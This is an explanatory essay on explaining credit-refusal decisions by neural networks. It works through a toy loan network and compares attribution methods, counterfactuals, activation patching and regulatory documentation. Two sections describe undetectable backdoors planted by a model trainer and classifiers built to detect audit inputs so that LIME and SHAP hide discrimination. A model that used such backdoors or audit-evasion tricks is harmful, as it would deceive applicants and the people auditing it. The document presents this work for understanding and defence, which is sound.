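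| Applicant | d | i | p | Postcode weight 1 | Postcode weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | *r* = 1, refusal | *r* = 1, refusal |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 0 | *r* = 0, approval | *r* = 0, approval |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 | *r* = 1, refusal | *r* = 0, approval |

For Z, *a* is 0 in both networks, but *b* is 1 in the first, which is enough for a refusal, and 0 in the second, so the lender approves the loan. A longer entry about the architecture would not help distinguish the networks, because it would be equally true of both.

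Setting the postcode weight to 0 does not change the outcome for X or Y. If every past applicant had resembled one of them, tests on past data could not have distinguished the original network from the changed one, and training could have produced either. But X would need a different explanation from each, because "You would have got the loan with less debt" is false for the original network and true for the changed one.

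### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Something similar happens with real networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that perform equally well on test data of the usual kind. The paper illustrates this with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5). Early case counts can't distinguish such pairs, but in the paper's simulation, two pairs that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

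The same researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same architecture (ResNet-50) and dataset (ImageNet). Only the random seed differed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but two of the models disagreed on average on about 16% of the test images. On ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects in less familiar settings, they disagreed on about 51%. ImageNet has a thousand categories, so some of these disagreements are two models making different mistakes about the same picture, which can't happen when the only answers are "approve" and "refuse". Models with a larger architecture, which reached 86.2% accuracy, disagreed on only about 6% of the ImageNet test images and 25% of the ObjectNet ones.

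An experiment by D'Amour and colleagues resembles a lender's problem because it measured how much language models relied on gender, which a decision should not depend on. They trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgments. The team then tested whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of this correlation. These differences would not appear in the architecture entry of a documentation form, which would be the same for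 all 100 models.

The evidence on credit is thinner but more direct. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) used 500 networks for each of several datasets, including German and Taiwanese credit records. The networks differed only in their random starting weights or in small changes to the training data, such as leaving out one person. Scores for how much each input contributed were often inconsistent from one network to another. A refused applicant might therefore get a different list of principal reasons just because the network had different random starting weights. The paper's remedy is to let 5 to 20 networks vote and to withhold a prediction when the vote is too close. Across 276 comparisons per dataset, no two such groups gave contradictory predictions, but a lender would still have to decide what to do about applicants who received no prediction.

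Two models can also make identical decisions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2020 study of two credit-scoring models whose predictions matched for every person in the data. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A lender using the first model may have a discrimination problem that comparing the two models' decisions would not reveal.

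Researchers use the term *predictive multiplicity* for cases where equally good models give conflicting predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), which defined the term, gives the example of a refused loan applicant who could receive contradictory explanations from competing models. It is less clear how many applicants this affects. Two models that each misjudge 10% of applicants can disagree about anywhere from none of them, if both misjudge the same applicants, to 20%, if their mistakes never overlap.

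*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found that similarly accurate models of prisoners' risk of reoffending agreed far more often than the theoretical worst case would suggest. The models were simple and interpretable, so the result may not carry over to neural networks. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models were more consistent on cases they were more likely to get right. If lending is similar, most applicants would get the same decision from any good model, while decisions near the cut-off would depend more on which model the lender happened to use. But agreement between models is of limited help to someone who has to explain a refusal, since the two models in the gender example agreed about everyone.

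*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that studies have generally measured how far models disagree, not whether the disagreement affects the outcome when a person makes the final decision. A loan officer who reads the score might correct an arbitrary difference or pass it on.

### What short descriptions are good for

Judging a 20-word entry by whether it explains X's refusal would be unfair, because it was written for other purposes. Oliver and Bommasani's chapter lists these as helping downstream companies integrate a model and meet their own legal duties, and helping authorities supervise. An engineer who knows that a model is a transformer of a certain size can estimate its running cost, and an analyst knows that it has attention heads to test. Standard entries make models easier to compare. If the listed architecture changes between two versions, a supervisor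 knows that the provider has replaced the network, though an unchanged entry is no evidence that the network is the same.

Companies and authorities can also request further information. Under the code, a downstream company may ask for what it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act, and the provider should normally answer within 14 days. For a high-risk system, the Act requires the system's provider and the model's supplier to specify the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement. A lender that builds its credit system on someone else's model should use this agreement to secure the access it needs to explain refusals, because the standard form won't provide it. A market surveillance authority that cannot get information about a general-purpose model can request it through the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever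 it considers relevant.

Other parts of Annex IV are more informative about a system's behaviour than its architecture is. Providers must document their test procedures, include signed test reports, and give the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. Testing a few applicants like Z would distinguish the two loan networks. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for each behaviour that ordinary accuracy tests do not guarantee. A supervisor with limited time would probably learn more from those results than from the design specifications.

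### What access to the weights adds

With the weights, the architecture and the code that runs them, an analyst can run any applicant's data through the network and record every activation. The analyst can also change a weight or an activation and see whether the decision changes. Every test of a network's internals depends on this access, and no written description can substitute for it.

Even in the loan network, where a glance at the weights shows whether the postcode can count, a single weight can mislead. Suppose the lender doubles the postcode weight to 2, so that the second unit computes

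b′ = ReLU(2p) = 2b

and then halves the weight that the next layer gives this unit, so that it adds *a* + ½*b*′. Since ½*b*′ = *b*, every applicant gets exactly the same score as before. A postcode weight of 2 looks twice as important as a weight of 1, but in this network it has the same effect. What a weight does depends on the weights that come after it, and in BERT there are 340 million of them. Nobody can read the logic of such a network off the list. An analyst has to reconstruct it by experiment, and researchers have begun to turn the circuits they find into statements for Annex IV.

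An analyst needs the documentation and the data as well as the weights to explain the loan network's decisions. The weights do not show that the third input is a postcode score, how the lender calculated that score, or which combinations of debt and postcode occur among real applicants. An authority that obtained only the weights could run the network on any three numbers but would not know what they stood for.

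### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Inspection also has a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model with a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the outcome. The company could then sell refused customers a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them which tiny changes to make, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank would approve the loan.

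The first backdoor construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a key. The altered classifier behaves normally unless an input contains a valid signature, which nobody can feasibly produce without the key. Someone who can only submit test applications to the original and altered models will not find one on which the two models differ. This guarantee does not cover an analyst who can look inside the model.

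The second construction applies to methods that draw the first layer of weights at random and train only what comes after. A dishonest company follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data, but chooses the supposedly random weights to hide a pattern in them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honest model, even given the architecture, all the weights and the training data.

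The proof rests on assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, which are standard in cryptography but unproven. For a method called random Fourier features, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a group of mutually connected points planted in a large random network. The white-box proof covers only these two simple kinds of model, and the paper leaves open whether other popular training methods allow the same trick.

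With a backdoor like this, an analyst could still rerun X's application and find out what affected the decision. But even an auditor who had studied every weight could not give general assurances, such as a promise that no small change to a loan amount ever turns a refusal into an approval.

Attackers with less control over training find it harder to hide a backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. A backdoor planted this way works only if the attacker's training procedure learns the rule that triggers it, so a defender can learn the rule by running the same procedure. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and access to the weights does not by itself provide those examples. In experiments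 on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The result does not cover attackers who tamper with the randomness of training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, or who write a secret directly into the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore looked for defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor. Training the model a little further may not remove it, and they showed that signature-based backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to each application can disable a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are. The bank could also supply the random numbers for training, or demand proof that the company drew them honestly. The sample answer on the *Model Documentation Form* has only the phrase "initialized with randomly selected weights", which would be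 true of an honest loan classifier and look just as true of a backdoored one.

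## Finding which inputs mattered

X is most likely to ask what on the application led to the refusal, and an analyst who can run the loan network can start there. *Input attribution* methods give each input a score for its contribution to the output. Counterfactual search looks for changes to the inputs that would have led to approval. In X's case, these methods give different answers even when the analyst makes no mistakes.

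### Gradients

A gradient is a slope. The gradient for debt is the change in *r* per unit of debt when the debt changes very slightly and everything else stays the same. Software can calculate it quickly, because training uses the same kind of calculation.

X's *a* and *b* add up to 2, and *r* stays at 1 for any sum of 1 or more. The gradients for debt, income and postcode are therefore all 0. They correctly show that a slight change to any of these inputs would not have altered X's score, but they don't explain why X was refused.

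Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the same problem with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only input and so accounts for the whole difference between f(2) and f(0). They therefore require *sensitivity*, meaning that if two cases differ in only one input and get different outputs, that input must get a nonzero score.

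### Integrated gradients

Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the case with a *baseline*, a reference input that the analyst chooses. It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradients along the way. The score for input *i* is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

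The baseline here is zero for all three inputs. Halfway from there to X, the debt is 1.5, the income 1 and the postcode score 0.5, so *a* + *b* has just reached 1. The gradients are 1, −1 and 1 up to that point and zero after it, so their averages over the whole line are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these averages by each input's total change (3, 2 and 1) gives scores of (1.5, −1.0, 0.5). The minus sign means that X's income counted in X's favour.

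The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between X's *r* and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*. For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and the analyst should check that the scores still add up to roughly that difference. The scores also depend only on what the network computes, not on how its weights are arranged, so they stay the same if the lender doubles the postcode weight and halves the next one, as in the previous section.

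With applicant Y as the baseline, the scores become (0.5, 0, 0.5). The score for income drops to zero because X and Y have the same income, so it can't explain why their outcomes differ. The score for debt falls because the baseline debt is now 2 instead of 0.

The scores change again if we use a third baseline, an approved applicant V with a debt of 3, an income of 4 and a postcode score of 0. Compared with V, X's scores are about (0, 0.33, 0.67). Debt no longer matters, and income now counts against X because X earns less than V.

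Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. The model outputs zero for the all-zero applicant, Y and V. But "no signal" is hard to define for a loan applicant, since someone with no debt and no income is still a particular kind of person.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a widely used method called SHAP on them. The analyst switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, notes how much the output changes at each step, and averages the changes over every possible order. As a formula, the score for input *i* is

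φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values.

Three inputs can be switched in six orders. With the all-zero baseline, *r* goes from 0 to 1 when either debt or the postcode is switched, and no later switch changes it. Switching income has no effect. Debt therefore gets a credit of 1 in the three orders where it comes before the postcode, and the postcode gets it in the other three. Averaging over the six orders gives scores of (0.5, 0, 0.5).

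Income scores 0 with Shapley values, but it scored −1.0 with integrated gradients and the same baseline. Integrated gradients include intermediate cases in which a little more income would have lowered the risk score, while Shapley values use only the baseline and actual values. An income of 2 makes no difference to someone without debt, whose *r* depends only on the postcode. It also doesn't help someone with a debt of 3, because the remaining gap of 1 is still enough for a refusal.

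With Y as the baseline, Shapley values are also (0.5, 0, 0.5), so the two methods agree. But they can disagree even when they share a sensible baseline. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual values are (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. The researchers concede that preferring either result "seems somewhat subjective".

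Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must add up to the output, absent inputs must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof assumes a definition of an "absent" input, which the analyst has to supply. SHAP usually replaces absent inputs with values from a group of background cases and averages the results. If that group consists of Y and V, X's scores are (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and the postcode looks twice as important as either debt or income. But debt and income matter to this network only through the gap between them. A lender that treats "debt relative to income" as one reason would give it a score of 0.5, the same as the postcode.

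Common versions of SHAP also assume that the inputs are independent. They therefore run the network on mixtures such as X's debt with someone else's income, which may not resemble any real applicant. The number of mixtures is also a problem, because it grows from eight with three inputs to more than a billion with 30. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, runs the network on only a sample of them and estimates the scores by fitting a linear formula.

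### LIME

Fitting a simple formula around one case is the idea behind LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had introduced a year earlier. The analyst creates many altered copies of the case, runs the network on each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. LIME then looks for the linear formula *g* that minimises

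Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the network's output and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is a weight that shrinks with the distance D from the original. The analyst also sets a limit K on the number of inputs in the formula. The multipliers in *g* are the scores.

Suppose the analyst makes all eight copies of X in which each input either keeps its value or becomes zero. With a very large σ, the copies count almost equally, and the fitted formula has scores of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and a constant of 0.25. It therefore predicts 1.25 for X, whose actual result is 1. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for this kind of mismatch. Kernel SHAP fits a similar formula, but its weights force the formula to give the correct result for both the baseline and X.

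With a very small σ, only X and the three copies with one altered input have noticeable weight. The lender refuses all four, so the scores shrink to (0, 0, 0). If K is 1, LIME has to drop either the debt or the postcode, although they are equally important.

LIME's results can also vary because the copies are normally a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined this source of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. An analyst can at least measure and report how well the formula fits the copies.

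### Counterfactual search

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations. To find one, the analyst searches for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the real case. The search raises λ step by step, which makes missing the target more and more costly, until it finds a close case with the desired result.

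No change to a single input reverses X's refusal, because either *a* or *b* alone is enough to cause it. Lowering the debt to 2 and the postcode score to 0 turns X into Y, and the lender approves the loan. A search that starts at X and follows gradients would not find this change, because the gradients there are all zero. In the 2017 paper, each search started from several random points, which helps.

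Smaller changes would also be enough, because *a* + *b* only has to fall below 1. The choice of d determines which one the search returns. If d adds up squared changes, the search spreads the change evenly, giving a debt of about 2.66, an income of 2.34 and a postcode score of 0.66. If d adds up absolute changes and gives postcode changes little weight, the answer could be a postcode score of 0 and a debt of 2.9. If it instead gives debt changes little weight, the answer could be a debt of 2 and a postcode score of 0.9. All three answers are true, but X would probably conclude from the second that the postcode was the problem and from the third that it was the debt.

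The paper reports the same effect in a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each student, the paper calculates which inputs would have produced an average prediction. One black student had a grade average of 2.4 and an exam score of 28.5. With plain squared distance, the result was a grade average of 4.8, an exam score of 29.4 and being white. When the distance accounted for how much each input normally varies, the result was an exam score of 35.8 and being white, with no change in grades.

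Both answers showed that race affected this student's prediction. But as the paper points out, race may still have mattered even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. For example, the applicant in the first section with a debt of 2.5, an income of 2 and a postcode score of 0.5 would have got the loan with a debt of 2.4. That counterfactual does not mention the postcode, but a postcode score of 0 would also have led to approval.

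A counterfactual also describes only how the network would respond to different inputs, so it doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant tried to change one. It treats the inputs as independent, but someone who moves to a better postcode may need a larger loan. For images, the smallest change that alters the result can be noise too faint to see, which doesn't help people understand the decision.

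| Method | Result for X (debt, income, postcode) | Main choices for the analyst | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | (0, 0, 0) | Which output to measure | Gradients, so normally the weights |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) from zero; (0.5, 0, 0.5) from Y | Baseline, number of steps | Gradients, so normally the weights |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0, 0.5) from zero or from Y | Baseline or background group, grouping of inputs | Ability to run the network |
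| LIME | From (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0, 0) | How to make copies, σ, K | Ability to run the network |
| Counterfactual search | No single change; debt 2 and postcode 0 together | Distance measure, which changes to allow | Ability to run the network |

### Explanations that ignore the network

An explanation of a network's output should change if the network does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the highlighted images before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of the training images, reaching over 95% accuracy, but did no better than chance on new images.

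Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same picture regardless of how many layers had random weights. The pictures looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network.

Integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that anyone judging by eye could have missed.

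Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image transformer and found little similarity between the pictures before and after. Passing is only a minimum requirement, though, because gradients pass and still give X three zeros.

### Practitioners whose tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and weighed against refusal according to another.

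The team then compared six methods, including all those above except counterfactual search, on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of the top *k* inputs that two methods have in common. For X and the all-zero baseline, the two largest integrated gradients, ignoring signs, are for debt and income, and the two largest Shapley values are for debt and postcode, so the agreement for *k* = 2 is one half.

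For a network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs. On images divided into patches, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP produced very similar rankings, with a correlation of about 0.90.

In a separate online study, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who worked with such methods. In 86% of the responses, participants either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. This is worrying for lenders, because a team that tries several methods and has no rule for choosing between them could pick the one whose explanation leaves out the postcode.

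Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Gradients and Shapley values differ because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, while Shapley values compare the input with a baseline. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggested training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. That would spare practitioners from choosing between methods, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

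### What the scores cannot show

A lender can't tell from X's scores of (0.5, 0, 0.5) whether less debt would have helped. Suppose the lender replaced the network's output formula with r = (a + b)/2. X would still get 1 and Y would still get 0. With Y as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values would both still be (0.5, 0, 0.5). But if X's debt fell to 2, the original network would still give 1, while the new one would give 0.5 and the lender would approve the loan.

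Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that is complete, in the sense above, and *linear*. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that inputs can vary continuously around the case in question, with at least part of the baseline lying outside that range. The second is that the family of possible models includes functions made of straight pieces, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent.

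Suppose an analyst uses the scores to decide whether slightly more debt raises or lowers the risk. By the theorem, the chance of a correct answer when more debt raises the risk and the chance when it lowers the risk add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is the total a coin toss achieves. The proof changes the model only away from the applicant, on the side of the baseline. Such changes can give the input any score without affecting how the model behaves near the applicant.

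A worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained 10 networks on each of five data tables, including one about credit approval, and each of three image sets. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the network responded, and checked whether the scores would have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. These results support the theorem for small changes, but the tests did not cover comparisons with a particular person such as Y.

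Their alternative is to run the model many times on altered inputs and see how the output changes. They showed that about 20,000 runs are enough to check 10 inputs for models whose output cannot change too abruptly. The check never gives a false alarm, and it has over a 90% chance of detecting when a 5% change in an input alters the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially if several inputs may change together, and reversing X's refusal requires changing at least two.

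### Networks built to deceive

LIME and SHAP run a network on artificial cases, and a dishonest lender can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers in two parts. The first part decided only on race or gender, while the second ignored both and used harmless inputs instead. A detector sent real-looking cases to the first part and artificial-looking cases to the second.

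The researchers tried this on data about reoffending, crime and German loans. The classifiers discriminated against real people, but race or gender did not look important in the LIME and SHAP explanations. For the loan network, Shapley values with the all-zero baseline require a run with a debt of 3, no income and a postcode score of 0. If nobody with such a profile applies, a detector could easily recognise that run as a test.

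*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. A simpler precaution is to test with realistic applications. The attack works only if the network discriminates among real applicants, so it must also discriminate among test cases that pass for real ones. An auditor who submitted X's application and then Y's would see the lender's true decisions on both.

### Unstable rankings and language models

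Even an honest lender with a fixed method can get unstable results when inputs carry overlapping information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two equally good models rely on two correlated inputs, such as income and savings, in opposite orders. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and savings first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A complete ranking, which here means one that has to put one of the two inputs first and not one whose scores add up, cannot leave them tied. The paper's proofs are computer-checked.

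A lender can give up completeness and report the two inputs as tied, which seems the most honest option when neither model is better. But the legal requirement applies to the model that made the decision, so if the lender used only one of the two, the right ranking is the one faithful to that model, even if retraining would reverse it.

In a language model, an analyst scores each token by adding up the scores of the numbers that represent it. The usual baseline sets those numbers to zero, which does not correspond to any actual text. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a translation system this way and found mostly sensible matches, such as the German "morgen" with the English "morning". They needed 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was so non-linear.

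Krishna and colleagues found that the methods agreed poorly on text. Their study used an LSTM, an older kind of network than the transformer, to sort news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 top-ranked words had the same rank in both lists. A chatbot's written refusal is even harder to explain, because each token depends on the ones before it. The analyst has to choose which token to explain, and a score for the word "unfortunately" may be of little use in explaining the decision.

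Some people use attention weights, which show how strongly a head draws on each token, as a shortcut for finding which inputs mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that inputs can also influence the output by routes other than attention. The same objection applies to transformers, where the residual stream and MLP layers also carry information.

### Which method suits which legal duty

Researchers have used input scores to find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The scores showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a chemistry network gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw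 in its architecture.

The scores are also exact once the analyst has fully specified the question. Anyone with access to the network can verify, for example, that compared with Y, and averaged over every order of switching, debt accounts for half of the difference in X's score. Most problems arise when people leave out the comparison and the averaging method, or read the score as a prediction of what changing an input would do.

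Shapley values or integrated gradients are a reasonable choice for finding the "principal reasons" in a US adverse action notice, because the notice only names factors and doesn't say what would have helped the applicant. Either of the comparison groups in the official commentary can serve as the baseline. Only inputs whose scores count towards the refusal qualify as reasons, so income, at −1.0, would not. Plain gradients would leave X's notice empty, and a strict limit on the number of inputs in LIME could drop a principal reason.

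In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice suggested that a person might learn to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Working this out calls for counterfactual tests, which only require running the system, so a lender that bought its model can carry them out without seeing the weights. X cannot learn from a list of scores or a single counterfactual that changing one input would not have been enough.

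In a small study, legal experts found both kinds of explanation hard to understand and short of information. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed SHAP and contrastive explanations of a credit decision to specialists in law and AI, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. Contrastive explanations are close to counterfactuals. The researchers could not conclude that either method complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help someone exercise their rights.

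Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that a bank owes its customers both a technical explanation and a justification, which is an argument from the facts of the case, the law and the contract. A justification could not replace the technical explanation, because the Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a bank could write a persuasive argument that had nothing to do with its network. But Górski is right that scores leave something out, because they can establish that the postcode counted against X, but X may also want to know why the lender was entitled to use it.

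## Finding which internal components mattered

X's input scores point to the debt and the postcode, but don't show how the network used them. The most common experiment for finding this out is *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that comes down to five steps:

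1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs.
2. Choose a number that measures the output.
3. Run the network on the first input and save its activations.
4. Run it on the second input, but overwrite one activation with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there.
5. Record how far the output moved, then repeat for the other components.

For example, a language model should continue "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". If copying one MLP layer's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run makes "Paris" more likely, that layer carries information about the landmark. The experiment can only find parts that handle the difference between the two prompts, so it would miss a part that recognises English, because both prompts are in English.

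For the loan network, X and Y are a natural pair, and *r* can measure the output.

| Run | Copied into it | a | b | r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y's *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | refusal |
| X | Y's *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 | refusal |
| X | Y's *a* and *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | approval |
| Y | X's *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | refusal |
| Y | X's *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 | refusal |

Copying activations from Y into X, which Heimersheim and Nanda call *noising*, tests which ones are necessary for the refusal by checking whether it breaks. Copying activations from X into Y, which they call *denoising*, tests which ones are sufficient to produce it. Here, noising one activation at a time reveals nothing, while denoising reveals both *a* and *b*. An analyst who used only noising might report that neither activation had anything to do with X's refusal.

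The opposite happens with W, the applicant from the first section whose *a* and *b* are both 0.5. For W, the network behaves as an AND gate. Noising either activation leads to approval, so noising finds both. Copying W's *a* or *b* into Y's run raises *r* only to 0.5, so denoising finds neither. In general, noising finds every input to an AND gate and denoising finds every input to an OR gate. An analyst rarely knows beforehand which kind of gate a network contains, so it makes sense to try both directions.

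The comparison case matters less here than it did for input scores. Replacing Y with V, the approved applicant with a debt of 3 and an income of 4, changed X's input scores. It would not change any result in the table, because V's *a* and *b* are also zero.

The output measure can change the result, though. Analysts often report what share of the difference between two runs a patch restores. Copying X's *a* into Y's run restores (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 100% of the difference in *r*, and so does copying *b*. If the analyst measures the sum *a* + *b* instead, each patch restores (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 50%.

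Researchers who study language models similarly choose between measuring a token's probability, which can't exceed 1, and its *logit*, the raw score from which the model calculates the probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends using the difference between two logits, such as those for "Paris" and "Rome", partly because measuring probability can miss parts that work against the correct answer. This is good advice for finding every contributor, but a lender who read "50%" as half a reason would wrongly conclude that X's postcode alone was not enough for a refusal.

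### What to put in place of a removed part

When there is no good comparison input, an analyst can *ablate* a component, which means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the case. The usual choices are zero, the mean over a dataset, or the value from another input chosen at random, which researchers call *resampling*. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a fourth, the constant that keeps the network's outputs as close as possible to the original ones:

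c* = argmin_c E[ L(M(x with A set to c), M(x)) ]

Here A is the component, M(x) is the output for input x, L measures how far apart two outputs are, and E averages over the inputs.

Suppose the analyst ablates *a* for X, Y and W, whose normal results are 1, 0 and 1. Their values of *a* are 1, 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.5.

| Replacement for *a* | Value | Sum of squared errors in *r* |
|---|---|---|
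| Zero | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Resampled | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 on average |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Using zero makes W's result too low, and using the mean makes Y's too high. The optimal value splits the error between the two results and does half as much damage as zero or the mean does.

Li and Janson prefer the least damaging value because a replacement deletes information about the case and can also insert false information, which they call *spoofing*. If resampling gives Y an *a* of 1, for example, the rest of the network treats Y as someone with too much debt. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the task where the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage from the other methods therefore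 came from the replacement value, not from the loss of information.

But the best constant for a group of inputs may explain a single refusal poorly. If the analyst sets both of X's activations to zero, the lender approves the loan. If the analyst uses the means instead, *a* + *b* is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the lender still refuses, because those are W's values. A disclosure that compares X with a specific approved applicant, such as Y, would be easier to understand and check.

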